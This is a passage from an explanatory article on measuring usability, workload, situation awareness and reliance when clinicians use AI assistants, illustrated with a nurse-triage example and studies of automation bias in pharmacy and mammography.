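| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 1 | 4 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 5 | 4 |
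| 10. I had to learn a lot before I could start | 2 | 3 |

The points add up to 35. Multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 87.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The score isn't a percentage. Products average around 68, so the nurse rated the assistant well above average.

The same nurse may have sent a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room ten minutes earlier. None of the statements covers whether patients got the right level, and a nurse who never learned of the mistake has no reason to lower the assistant's score for it. The FDA notes that a participant can make several use errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. Misplaced confidence even raises the score on statement 9. Some safety features will lower the score, since a nurse who has to acknowledge every change of level may reasonably call the assistant cumbersome. The questionnaire can still help show whether nurses will want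 to use the product.

### How many users are enough?

Fifteen people is a tiny sample next to the 1,000 cases in the assistant's benchmark. To see what it can find, suppose a problem affects a share p of users. Each participant has a probability of 1−p of not running into it, so all n participants miss it with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them runs into it is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

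Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer found in 1993 that a single user ran into about 31% of the problems, on average, across the projects they studied. With p = 0.31, the formula implies that five users would be expected to find about 84% of the problems (1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84), which is the basis of Nielsen's advice that five users are enough. But a problem that affects 5% of people has only a 54% chance of appearing even in a test with fifteen users (1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54).

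| Share of users affected | 5 users | 15 users | 30 users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31% | 0.84 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

An error can therefore be common even if nobody makes it in a test. If 18% of all nurses would make a particular error, about one test in twenty with 15 nurses would still show no errors, because (1 − 0.18)¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. A test of 15 nurses without an error thus gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 18% on the error rate. (The rule of three, 3/n, approximates this bound as 20%.) To bring the bound below 5%, the team would need 59 nurses without an error, and to bring it below 1%, 299.

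Laura Faulkner tested the five-user advice in 2003. She had 60 people use the same software, then drew 100 samples of each size from the results. According to the FDA, samples of five found 86% of the known problems on average, almost exactly what the formula predicts, but the worst sample found only 55%. Samples of fifteen found 97% on average, and the worst found 90%. The FDA cites these results to support its minimum of 15. However, they come from one piece of software, and the "known" problems are only those the 60 people ran into. The percentages also count every problem equally, whether it is a confusing label or a fatal error.

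The FDA puts little trust in the formula, which assumes that every participant is equally likely to meet a given problem. That is rarely true. Suppose new nurses make up 10% of the staff, and a problem affects half of them but no experienced nurses. It then affects 5% of all nurses, so fifteen nurses picked at random have a 54% chance of revealing it, while fifteen new nurses would almost certainly reveal it. Choosing the right participants can reveal more problems than adding participants, which is a good reason to set a minimum for each group. The results also depend on the observers, since the National Research Council cites several reports of different teams finding different problems in the same system.

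The agency's main reply to complaints about small samples is that these tests are meant to find causes, not measure rates. If one nurse in fifteen acts on an out-of-date level because of the "Update" button, the team should fix the button whether the true rate is 2% or 20%. This is convincing for errors that appear in the test, but the team can't investigate the cause of an error it never saw. A developer who advertises "no use errors in testing" also invites buyers to read the result as a rate. If an assistant is sometimes wrong, a hospital also needs to know how often nurses follow it when it is wrong, and a test with fifteen nurses can give only a rough estimate of that.

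### What AI adds

An infusion pump normally does the same thing each time someone presses the same buttons. An assistant built on a language model may recommend level 2 to one nurse and level 3 to the next for the same patient. If the second nurse then makes a mistake, the observers can't tell whether the difference came from the nurse or the recommendation. The team can replay saved recommendations so that every nurse sees the same ones, but a saved answer may not fit what a particular nurse typed. The team can also run the assistant live and record every output, which is more realistic but harder to analyse. A sensible test would include some of each.

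Live testing also gives testers few chances to observe the cases that matter most, those in which the assistant is wrong. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and each nurse sees ten patients, about 60% of the nurses will never see a wrong recommendation (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so testers often plant mistakes, known as seeded errors.

Wrong answers from a language model also tend to look plausible. Observers can see a nurse hesitate or try again when a menu is confusing, but a nurse who accepts a well-written but wrong recommendation shows no sign of trouble. The observers will miss the error unless they know the right level for each patient beforehand, so they need an answer key, just as a benchmark does. Julee Henry, a human factors specialist at Emergo by UL, advises manufacturers to assess how people interpret and act on an AI's output as well as how they operate the device. The cause of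 an error is also harder to trace. If the screen showed a level without the symptoms behind it, the designers can change that. But if the stated reasons were plausible too, changing the screen may not be enough, and the developer may have to improve the model.

Finally, a developer can replace the assistant's underlying model a month after the validation test. Suppose nurses have learned that the assistant does poorly with children, so they always check those cases. An update makes it better with children and worse with elderly patients. Its benchmark score goes up, but the nurses are still checking the children's cases when they should now be checking those of elderly patients.

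Rebecca Mathias and colleagues at TU Dresden, Oxford and Geneva University Hospital deal with such changes in a guide for manufacturers and evaluators, *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the journal NEJM AI published in 2026. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) lists the risks it covers:

- users misunderstanding the output
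- too much or too little trust
- automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking
- loss of skill
- stress caused by the technology
- use for purposes beyond the intended one
- errors when the system changes or has different modes

The researchers drew on existing standards, the literature and discussions with experts, and they have not yet tried their recommendations on real products. So the guide is a reasonable checklist, but there is no evidence yet that following it makes a device safer.

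Several of these risks take months to develop. A nurse won't lose the skill of triage during a one-hour session, or start using the assistant to decide who can go home. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* points out that usability standards for medical devices concentrate on laboratory settings, and Mathias and colleagues recommend that manufacturers keep monitoring how people use a product after its release. A hospital could, for instance, record how often nurses overrule the assistant. If the figure fell from 8% to 1% over six months, the assistant might have improved, or the nurses might have stopped checking it. To find out which, the hospital would have to compare a sample of the accepted recommendations with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

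## How are workload and situation awareness measured?

Two nurses in a validation test might each assign eight patients the right triage level, even though one had time to spare and the other was barely keeping up and had lost track of who was in the waiting room. A count of use errors would miss this difference, which would probably show on a busier night. Testers can look for it sooner by measuring workload, the demand a task places on a person relative to what that person can give, and situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Neither can be observed directly, so testers infer them from ratings, answers to questions, response times or signals from the body. These measures often give conflicting results.

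### NASA-TLX

The best-known measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). According to its manual, NASA researchers developed it over three years, using more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. After a task, the user rates six aspects of it, each by marking a point on a line scored from 0 to 100.

People mean different things by "workload". Some think mainly of time pressure, and others of how hard they had to concentrate. The user therefore also weights the six scales, by looking at every possible pair of them, 15 in all, and picking the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight (w) is the number of times the user picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the mean of the ratings (r), weighted in this way:

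workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

A nurse who has just finished a busy session with the triage assistant might answer:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Performance (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
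| Total | | 15 | 995 |

The score is 995 / 15, or about 66. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a low rating means the nurse was satisfied with the result. NASA warns that this order has confused some people.

Many researchers skip the weighting to save time, as *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes, and average the six ratings. The same nurse's "raw" score would be 51, because the low rating for physical demand counts as much as the high one for time pressure. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006), Sandra Hart, who helped to develop the questionnaire, looked at 29 studies that compared the two versions. Some found the raw score more sensitive to differences between tasks, some found it less sensitive, and some found the two equally sensitive. Either version works for comparing two screens, provided the testers use the same one for both. A hospital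 that compared one supplier's raw 51 with another's weighted 66 could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in workload.

The separate ratings often help designers more than the total does. A nurse who reports high time pressure might benefit if the assistant read vital signs directly from the monitor, while one who reports high frustration may be struggling with the "Update" button.

A single score is hard to interpret. Hart wrote that researchers were still a long way from a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high for safety. People also rate a task against whatever they have just done, so a nurse will probably rate a moderately busy session higher after a quiet one than after a frantic one. Testers can reduce this problem by varying the order of the sessions and letting everyone practise on an easy and a hard example first.

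Nurses, who can't stop to fill in a form between patients, may be able to rate their workload later. In two simulation studies that NASA cites, people who rated their workload while watching a replay of what they had done gave much the same ratings as they had at the time.

### Secondary tasks and signals from the body

Testers can also measure how much capacity the nurse has left for a second task, such as pressing a pedal as soon as they notice a small light that comes on at random. If a nurse takes 0.6 seconds on average to respond with the old software and 0.9 seconds with the assistant, the assistant is probably taking up more attention. This method doesn't depend on the nurse's opinion, but the pedal adds to the workload it is meant to measure. Some nurses will also ignore the light when a patient needs them, as they should, while others will keep pressing and neglect the patient.

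Physiological measures include heart rate, pupil size and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. They can be taken continuously without asking the nurse any questions. But pupils also respond to the brightness of the room, and the heart speeds up when a nurse walks quickly down a corridor. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a European guide to evaluating digital assistants in aviation, uses the term "selectivity" to mean that a measure responds to changes in workload and not to other changes. The guide also recommends checking whether a measure can distinguish between sources of workload, whether it works at both low and high workload, and whether it interferes with the job.

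These measures can conflict with one another and with performance. Suppose nurses get 95% of patients right with either of two screens, but their NASA-TLX score is 45 with one and 66 with the other. They are probably maintaining their accuracy on the second screen by trying harder, which they may not be able to do for a whole twelve-hour shift. In another test, the ratings might be the same for both screens while responses to the light are slower with one. The nurses may have rated the whole session, while the slower responses may have come from a few overloaded minutes. Averaging the results would hide both findings. Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, advise the US Army to use several complementary measures, which makes sense as long as testers decide in advance what each one is for.

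### Too much to do, and too little

Overload is the more familiar danger. If a nurse needs four minutes per patient and phone calls take ten minutes of each hour, the nurse can triage at most 12 or 13 patients an hour. If 14 arrive, the queue grows, and the obvious way to save time is to accept the assistant's recommendations without reading the reasons.

Underload is harder to notice. Suppose a hospital lets the assistant assign levels by itself and asks a nurse to watch for mistakes. If the nurse checks 20 cases an hour and the assistant is wrong in one case out of 200, a mistake will appear about once every ten hours. Few people can stay alert that long when nothing happens. When a mistake does appear, the nurse may have to go from doing almost nothing to reassessing a very sick patient within seconds.

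Such a job can get a high NASA-TLX score, though testers might expect a low one. Hart cites research showing that only watching for rare events can be very demanding, because it takes effort to pay attention while bored. A high score could therefore mean that the nurse has too much to do or too little, and these problems call for opposite remedies. The time-pressure rating would help testers tell the two apart, since a bored nurse has no reason to mark it high.

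### The three levels of situation awareness

Most research on situation awareness uses a model by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels. For a triage nurse they might be:

1. **Perception.** The nurse sees that the oxygen level of the man in chair 4 has fallen to 89%.
2. **Comprehension.** The nurse understands that he is now more urgent than the level the assistant gave him 20 minutes ago.
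3. **Projection.** The nurse expects him to need a resuscitation bay soon, and realises that the last free one is about to go to a patient arriving by ambulance.

A nurse can succeed at one level and fail at the next, and the design fault may be different at each level. Larger figures on the screen might help a nurse who didn't see the oxygen reading, but they wouldn't help one who saw it and didn't connect it with a level that was out of date.

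### Freezing the simulation

Endsley also devised the most widely used test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers run a realistic simulation and stop it at moments the participant can't predict. The screens go blank, the participant answers questions about the situation, and the simulation resumes. Afterwards the testers compare the answers with what was actually happening. The questions should have clear right and wrong answers and cover only things the user needs to know, as *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out, so the team has to analyse the job before writing them. For the triage nurse they might include:

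| Level | Question | Where the right answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Which waiting patients have an oxygen level below 92%? | The simulated monitors |
| Perception | What level did the assistant give the patient in chair 4? | The assistant's log |
| Comprehension | Which waiting patient most needs a doctor now? | A panel of doctors, before the test |
| Comprehension | Whose level no longer matches their vital signs? | The monitors and the panel |
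| Projection | Who will be the next to wait longer than their level allows? | The simulation's clock |
| Projection | If an ambulance arrives in ten minutes, will a resuscitation bay be free? | The script of the scenario |

Suppose nurses answer 75% of the perception questions and 70% of the projection questions correctly without the assistant, and 80% and 50% with it. The average would drop from 72.5% to 65%. Designers would learn more from the separate scores, which suggest that nurses using the assistant still read the screen but think ahead less.

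*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found more evidence for SAGAT than for any rival measure. In 152 studies where researchers expected a difference in awareness between two conditions, such as experts and novices, SAGAT detected one 85.5% of the time. In the 64 studies that used it as intended, it did so 94% of the time. These percentages are encouraging but probably too high. They depend on the researchers' expectations being correct, studies that find an expected difference are easier to publish, and Endsley did the count herself.

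De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, are much more critical. They object that participants begin to forget details while still answering, and that three or four freezes can't capture how awareness rises and falls over half an hour.

Their most serious objection is that people don't try to memorise what they can look up. A nurse with a good display may never learn the oxygen level of the man in chair 4, because they can check it at a glance. When the screen goes blank, that nurse does worse than a colleague who has to keep everything in their head. De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams planned a task using voice alone, video or a data link. SAGAT scores fell as the equipment got better, so anyone choosing by score would have given the teams the worst equipment. Hospitals could make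 the same mistake with an assistant that keeps track of the waiting room. The objection applies most to perception questions, since a nurse who can look up every reading still has to realise that one of them is out of date.

In another experiment by the same researchers, 86 people watched six dials for about ten minutes and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and the participants wrote down the state of the dials. Their written answers were a poor guide to how well they did the task. An eye-tracking score, the share of crossings during which a participant had looked at the right dial, was a better guide, and its correlation with performance across participants was 0.78. But watching dials depends almost entirely on looking in the right place, which favours eye tracking. A nurse can look straight at a reading of 89% without understanding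 what it means, and an eye-tracking score would not detect this.

### Questions during the work

Some testers leave the simulation running and ask one question at a time, often through an actor. An actor playing a ward sister might phone the triage desk and ask which patient will need a bed next. In the best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the nurse can put off the question until a convenient moment and may look at the screen before answering. The testers record whether the answer is right and how long it takes. A nurse who answers in three seconds probably knew the answer or knew exactly where to find it, while one who takes fifteen seconds had to search.

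SPAM avoids the memory problem and doesn't require real work to stop. But nurses who postpone questions will answer them in quiet moments, when their awareness is probably better than usual. A slow answer may also mean the nurse was busy rather than unaware. In the 2026 review, SPAM detected an expected difference only 64% of the time, and its scores were related to workload.

The questions can also disrupt the job. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found such an effect from SAGAT's freezes. De Winter and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which freezes did make performance worse. A careful team would therefore run some sessions without questions and compare the results.

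### Asking people how aware they were

The cheapest method is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire that people complete after the task. In its short form, users rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the situation (U), how much attention it demanded (D) and how much attention they had to supply (S). The score is

SA = U − (D − S)

The idea is that awareness suffers when demand exceeds supply. Suppose a nurse rates both understanding and supply as 5. On a quiet evening, with a demand of 2, the score is 5 − (2 − 5) = 8. On a busy evening, with a demand of 6, it is 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. The score halves although the nurse reports understanding the situation just as well. Two of the three ratings are about workload, so it isn't surprising that some studies have found that SART scores correlate with NASA-TLX scores.

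Like the System Usability Scale, the rating of understanding has a more basic flaw. A nurse who never noticed the falling oxygen level will still report good awareness. Ratings also depend on the outcome, since people who did well tend to assume they knew what was going on. Most studies that used both SART and question-based tests found no significant correlation between them. SART may still be useful for measuring confidence. If nurses rate their understanding at 6 out of 7 but get half of the SAGAT questions wrong, the combination is more worrying than either result alone.

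EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, developed both kinds of measure for its controllers. Its report proposes one set of questions for use during a simulation and a separate questionnaire on what controllers themselves consider important. For medical staff, *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* reviewed 15 instruments and could not recommend any as the most suitable, because good evidence that they cover the right content was lacking.

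### What happens when automation fails

Automation can improve everyday results while leaving people less able to cope when it stops working. The main evidence for this is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on tasks such as air traffic control, fault-finding and flying drones. At a higher degree, the machine did more of a step, or did a later step, such as choosing an action instead of only displaying information.

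For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means that the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 that it fell with every step. The averages were:

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
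| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by users | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures describe how consistently the results moved in one direction, not how far, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how many more patients would come to harm during a breakdown. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two.

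The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. For the triage assistant, this is the difference between displaying a patient's readings as a graph and recommending a level. The correlation in these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The −0.90 is therefore weak evidence for a design rule that people should stay involved in the decision, though the rule is plausible because someone who has to choose must first work out what is going on.

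Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from a laboratory task. An experienced nurse has colleagues, habits and a feel for sick patients that a student at a simulator lacks. Such experience could reduce the effect of a breakdown, though years of relying on the assistant could also erode it.

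A breakdown is also easier to handle than a plausible but wrong recommendation, because people know when a breakdown has happened. They have no such warning that the recommendation is wrong, and automation bias becomes the main concern.

### Drivers taking back control

Researchers have studied this handover most closely in cars that drive themselves part of the time. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat does something else. An alarm then sounds, and the driver has to take over. The testers measure how quickly the driver reacts and how well they steer and brake.

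Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers five or seven seconds to deal with an obstacle in their lane. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. A fast reaction is therefore a poor sign of readiness. A driver can have their hands back on the wheel before knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour whenever they felt ready, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Averages don't show the slowest times, which matter most for safety. If a designer allowed six seconds because that is the typical time, about half of the drivers who had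 been reading would not be ready.

Findings are less clear for partly automated cars, in which the driver has to keep watching the road. In the introduction to their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found that automation pushed workload away from a suitable level, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving. One likely reason is that some drivers use the attention freed by automation to watch the traffic more carefully, while others look at their phones.

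### Is "situation awareness" only a label?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that terms such as "situation awareness" and "complacency" replace one label with another, and that nobody could prove explanations based on them wrong. Suppose a patient with a heart attack dies in the waiting room, and the investigators conclude that the nurse had lost situation awareness. Their evidence is that the nurse didn't notice how ill the patient was, but they also use the loss of situation awareness to explain why the nurse didn't notice. Because the investigators know the patient died, they can also pick out the one remark about chest pain that mattered, which the nurse heard among a hundred others.

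Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it separately, by comparing what people believe with what is true. A plane on autopilot may fly perfectly while its pilot doesn't know its altitude. Poor awareness then predicts trouble if the autopilot fails, and tests could show that prediction to be false. They added that the concept helps with diagnosis, because a person who doesn't know what is happening needs a different remedy from one who knows but chooses badly.

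The reply works for a test in which somebody asks the questions before anything has gone wrong. It doesn't apply to an accident report, where the only evidence of lost awareness is the accident. Some research falls between the two. Onnasch and colleagues counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of poor awareness. Part of their evidence that automation reduces awareness is therefore evidence that people made mistakes, the same circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel criticize.

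If situation awareness is real and SAGAT measures it, people with higher SAGAT scores should usually perform better. De Winter and colleagues list studies with correlations of up to 0.81, but many had fewer than 50 participants, and several other studies found no relationship. In the largest study, with 190 people in a simple driving simulator, the correlation between SAGAT scores and avoiding crashes was 0.44. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive link between situation awareness and performance.

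A moderate link between SAGAT scores and job performance could have another cause, such as a good memory, which would help with both the job and the questions. In a study of 89 people doing an air traffic control task, SAGAT scores added too little to predictions based on standard psychological tests. This is a reasonable objection to using SAGAT to select staff, but it is less of a problem when testers compare two screens. If the same nurses use both, or testers assign nurses to each at random, memory can't explain a difference between the screens.

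Testers can avoid much of the dispute over situation awareness as a theory by reporting the answers themselves. For example, designers can act on the finding that nine of 15 nurses did not know that the patient's level was out of date.

### Chatbots and teams of agents

Chatbots create a kind of workload that older questionnaires don't measure separately. Users have to decide what to ask, whether the answer is sound, and whether they are competent to judge it. These tasks require metacognition, the monitoring and directing of one's own thinking. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) studied these demands in 15 people who used a chatbot built on GPT-4o to look into health problems such as migraine and high blood pressure. Each participant worked through two of six invented scenarios while thinking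 aloud.

Thinking aloud suits this purpose because it can show whether a person was struggling with the symptoms or with the chatbot, which a NASA-TLX rating of 70 for mental demand can't. But talking takes effort and may prompt people to reflect more than they would alone. Someone imagining a migraine also has less at stake than someone who has one. Ramesh and colleagues chose participants for variety, so their study can identify kinds of demand but can't show how common or how heavy they are. To compare two chatbots, testers would do better to let people work in silence and collect the ratings afterwards.

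Supervising AI agents is closer to the monitoring jobs in the automation experiments. A software developer might have several agents writing code at once and check each one when it stops. If an agent works for 12 minutes between checks and each check takes three minutes, one person can keep

12 / 3 + 1 = 5

agents busy. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. It is a ceiling rather than a sensible target, because a developer with five agents spends every minute checking. If one check takes ten minutes, the other agents have to wait or, worse, the developer waves their work through. The developer also has to recall what each agent was doing. If this adds a minute to each check, the ceiling falls to 12 / 4 + 1 = 4. Testers could measure that extra minute directly, by timing how long people take to find their place when they switch from one agent to another.

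They could also adapt the questions from SAGAT. During a session with four agents, a tester might ask:

- Which agent is waiting for your approval?
- Which two agents are changing the same file?
- Which agent is working from an instruction you have since changed?
- Which agent is about to do something you can't undo?

Developers normally have logs and a dashboard, so leaving the screen on and timing their answers would be fairer than blanking it. The times would also help judge the dashboard. If developers need 40 seconds to find out which agent is about to delete a database, and the agent will delete it in 20, the dashboard isn't good enough.

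The National Academies committee called for research on how teams of people and AI perform at or beyond the limits of what the AI can do. For coding agents, one such test would copy the breakdown experiments. An agent completes two-thirds of a job while a developer supervises, then stops, and the developer has to finish the job by hand. A comparison group does the whole job without an agent. If the supervising developers take longer over the last third or leave more faults in it, the difference is an effect of having let the agent do the earlier work. The testers could repeat the experiment with each developer supervising one, three or five agents to find out how quickly that effect grows.

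## How do testers measure whether people catch an AI's mistakes?

A nurse who knows exactly what is happening in the waiting room may still accept a wrong recommendation. To find out how often this happens, testers have to know which recommendations were wrong and see how each nurse responded to them.

### Trust and reliance

Testers measure trust, which is an attitude, by asking people about it, and reliance, which is behaviour, by observing them. A nurse who rates their trust in the triage assistant at 40 out of 100 but accepts every recommendation on a busy night has low trust and high reliance. Reliance matters more for safety because the patient gets the triage level the nurse assigns, whatever the nurse thinks of the software.

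Trust is also hard to compare between studies. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies, of which 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. People also don't reliably know whether advice has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* compared the diagnoses of 185 medical students before and after they used AI. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the ratings reflected whether the AI had changed a student's mind but not whether the change was an improvement.

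To measure reliance, testers sort decisions into four groups:

| | Nurse follows the advice | Nurse rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. In the earlier example where nurses did worse than the assistant alone, they followed 40 of its 50 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 80%, and rejected 60 of its 950 right ones, an under-reliance rate of about 6%. Dividing 40 and 60 by all 1,000 patients instead would give 4% and 6%, which would make over-reliance look like the smaller problem.

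A nurse who had already chosen level 4 before the assistant wrongly recommended it was not swayed by the advice. Testers can tell whether advice changed someone's answer by recording the person's own answer first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 doctors who work in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, and after each one saw the answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites medical texts, and could change their own. Doctors switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the decisions where they were wrong and CORA was right (110 of 171), and kept their own answer in 64.6% of those where they were right and CORA was wrong (31 of 48), though ideally both figures would be 100%.

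Few researchers report results this way. Chanda and colleagues cite a review that found more than 95% of 519 studies of language models in healthcare used accuracy as the main measure. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* (Merola, Sosa-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies of AI that reads ultrasound images of growths in the gut wall. None was designed to test whether wrong advice could lead a doctor to abandon a correct reading.

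### A formula for team accuracy

The accuracy of people using an AI depends on how often the AI is right and on what people do in each case:

T = a·k + (1−a)·c

Here a is the AI's accuracy, k is how often people decide correctly when its advice is right, and c is how often they decide correctly when its advice is wrong. Suppose nurses decide correctly 98% of the time when the advice is right. One assistant is 95% accurate, and nurses catch 30% of its mistakes. Another is 90% accurate, but nurses catch 70% of its mistakes, perhaps because it shows which symptoms it used.

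0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.946

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.952

The nurses do slightly better with the less accurate assistant. A hospital that chose by benchmark score would pick the more accurate one, which would be the right choice only if nurses caught more than 42% of its mistakes.

The formula also shows when people improve on the AI. With the assistant that is right 95% of the time, nurses get 1.9% of all cases wrong by overruling good advice (0.95 × 0.02). To make up for this, they must catch at least 38% of its mistakes (0.019 / 0.05). If they caught only 30%, the hospital would get more cases right by letting the assistant decide alone.

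Correcting an AI's mistake requires knowledge as well as a willingness to disagree. A nurse may distrust a recommendation of level 4 and choose level 3 for a patient who needed level 2. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so c was 34%. This is much lower than 64.6% because c also counts 44 cases in which the doctor's first answer was wrong too, and none of those doctors reached the right answer.

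### Designing a seeded-error test

Before testers plant errors in an AI's output, they have to decide how many to include, how noticeable to make them, and how to find out what people would have done without the AI's advice.

Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice shows which decisions the advice changed. But it also makes everyone think about the case first, which nurses on a real shift may not do, and some people will correct themselves simply because they get a second look. Testers can instead have people do the same cases without AI some weeks earlier, although practice or memory may then affect the results. They can also compare separate groups with and without AI, which avoids these problems but doesn't show which individual decisions the advice changed. Testers need some unaided baseline to tell whether the AI led people into a mistake. In *The Influence of Large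 Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, a response counted as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That rule alone would also count trainees who would have made the same mistake without AI.

Testers have to compromise between a realistic error rate and a test of manageable length. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that checks whether the pills in a bottle match the prescription, in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. The AI is right 98.5% of the time, so a pharmacist would have to check about 1,360 bottles to encounter 21 mistakes. The researchers instead chose 100 bottles, 21 of which the AI had misidentified. In three of those 21 cases, the AI still gave the right advice because the bottle did contain the wrong pills, though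 not the ones the AI had named.

The errors should also resemble those the AI really makes. If the triage assistant recommends level 5 for an unconscious patient, almost every nurse will object. The catch rate will be excellent, but the hospital will learn little about whether nurses catch subtler mistakes. A good source of realistic errors is the list of cases the assistant got wrong on its benchmark. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), a later pharmacy experiment, used the model's own failures, and in 93% of them the model had confused pills of the same colour and shape. The test should also include problems the AI fails to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the automation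 didn't flag it.

Frequent seeded errors make people more watchful than they would be in real use, because people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this again when people labelled sets of items with different shares of targets. In one condition, where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. A pharmacist who sees the AI fail on every fifth bottle learns to expect failures, while one whose AI fails on one bottle in 65 has little reason to look for them. Feedback adds to the difference, because Kim and colleagues told pharmacists after every bottle whether the AI had been right, but a pharmacist at work may never find out.

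A typical seeded-error test therefore probably overstates how many mistakes people would catch, and it may also overstate how often they would reject good advice. Testers can reduce both problems by giving each participant only one or two errors among many ordinary cases, but they need far more participants to do so.

### Mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built confidence in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

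| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but it doesn't measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have without AI. They had an AI suggestion for every image, and correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

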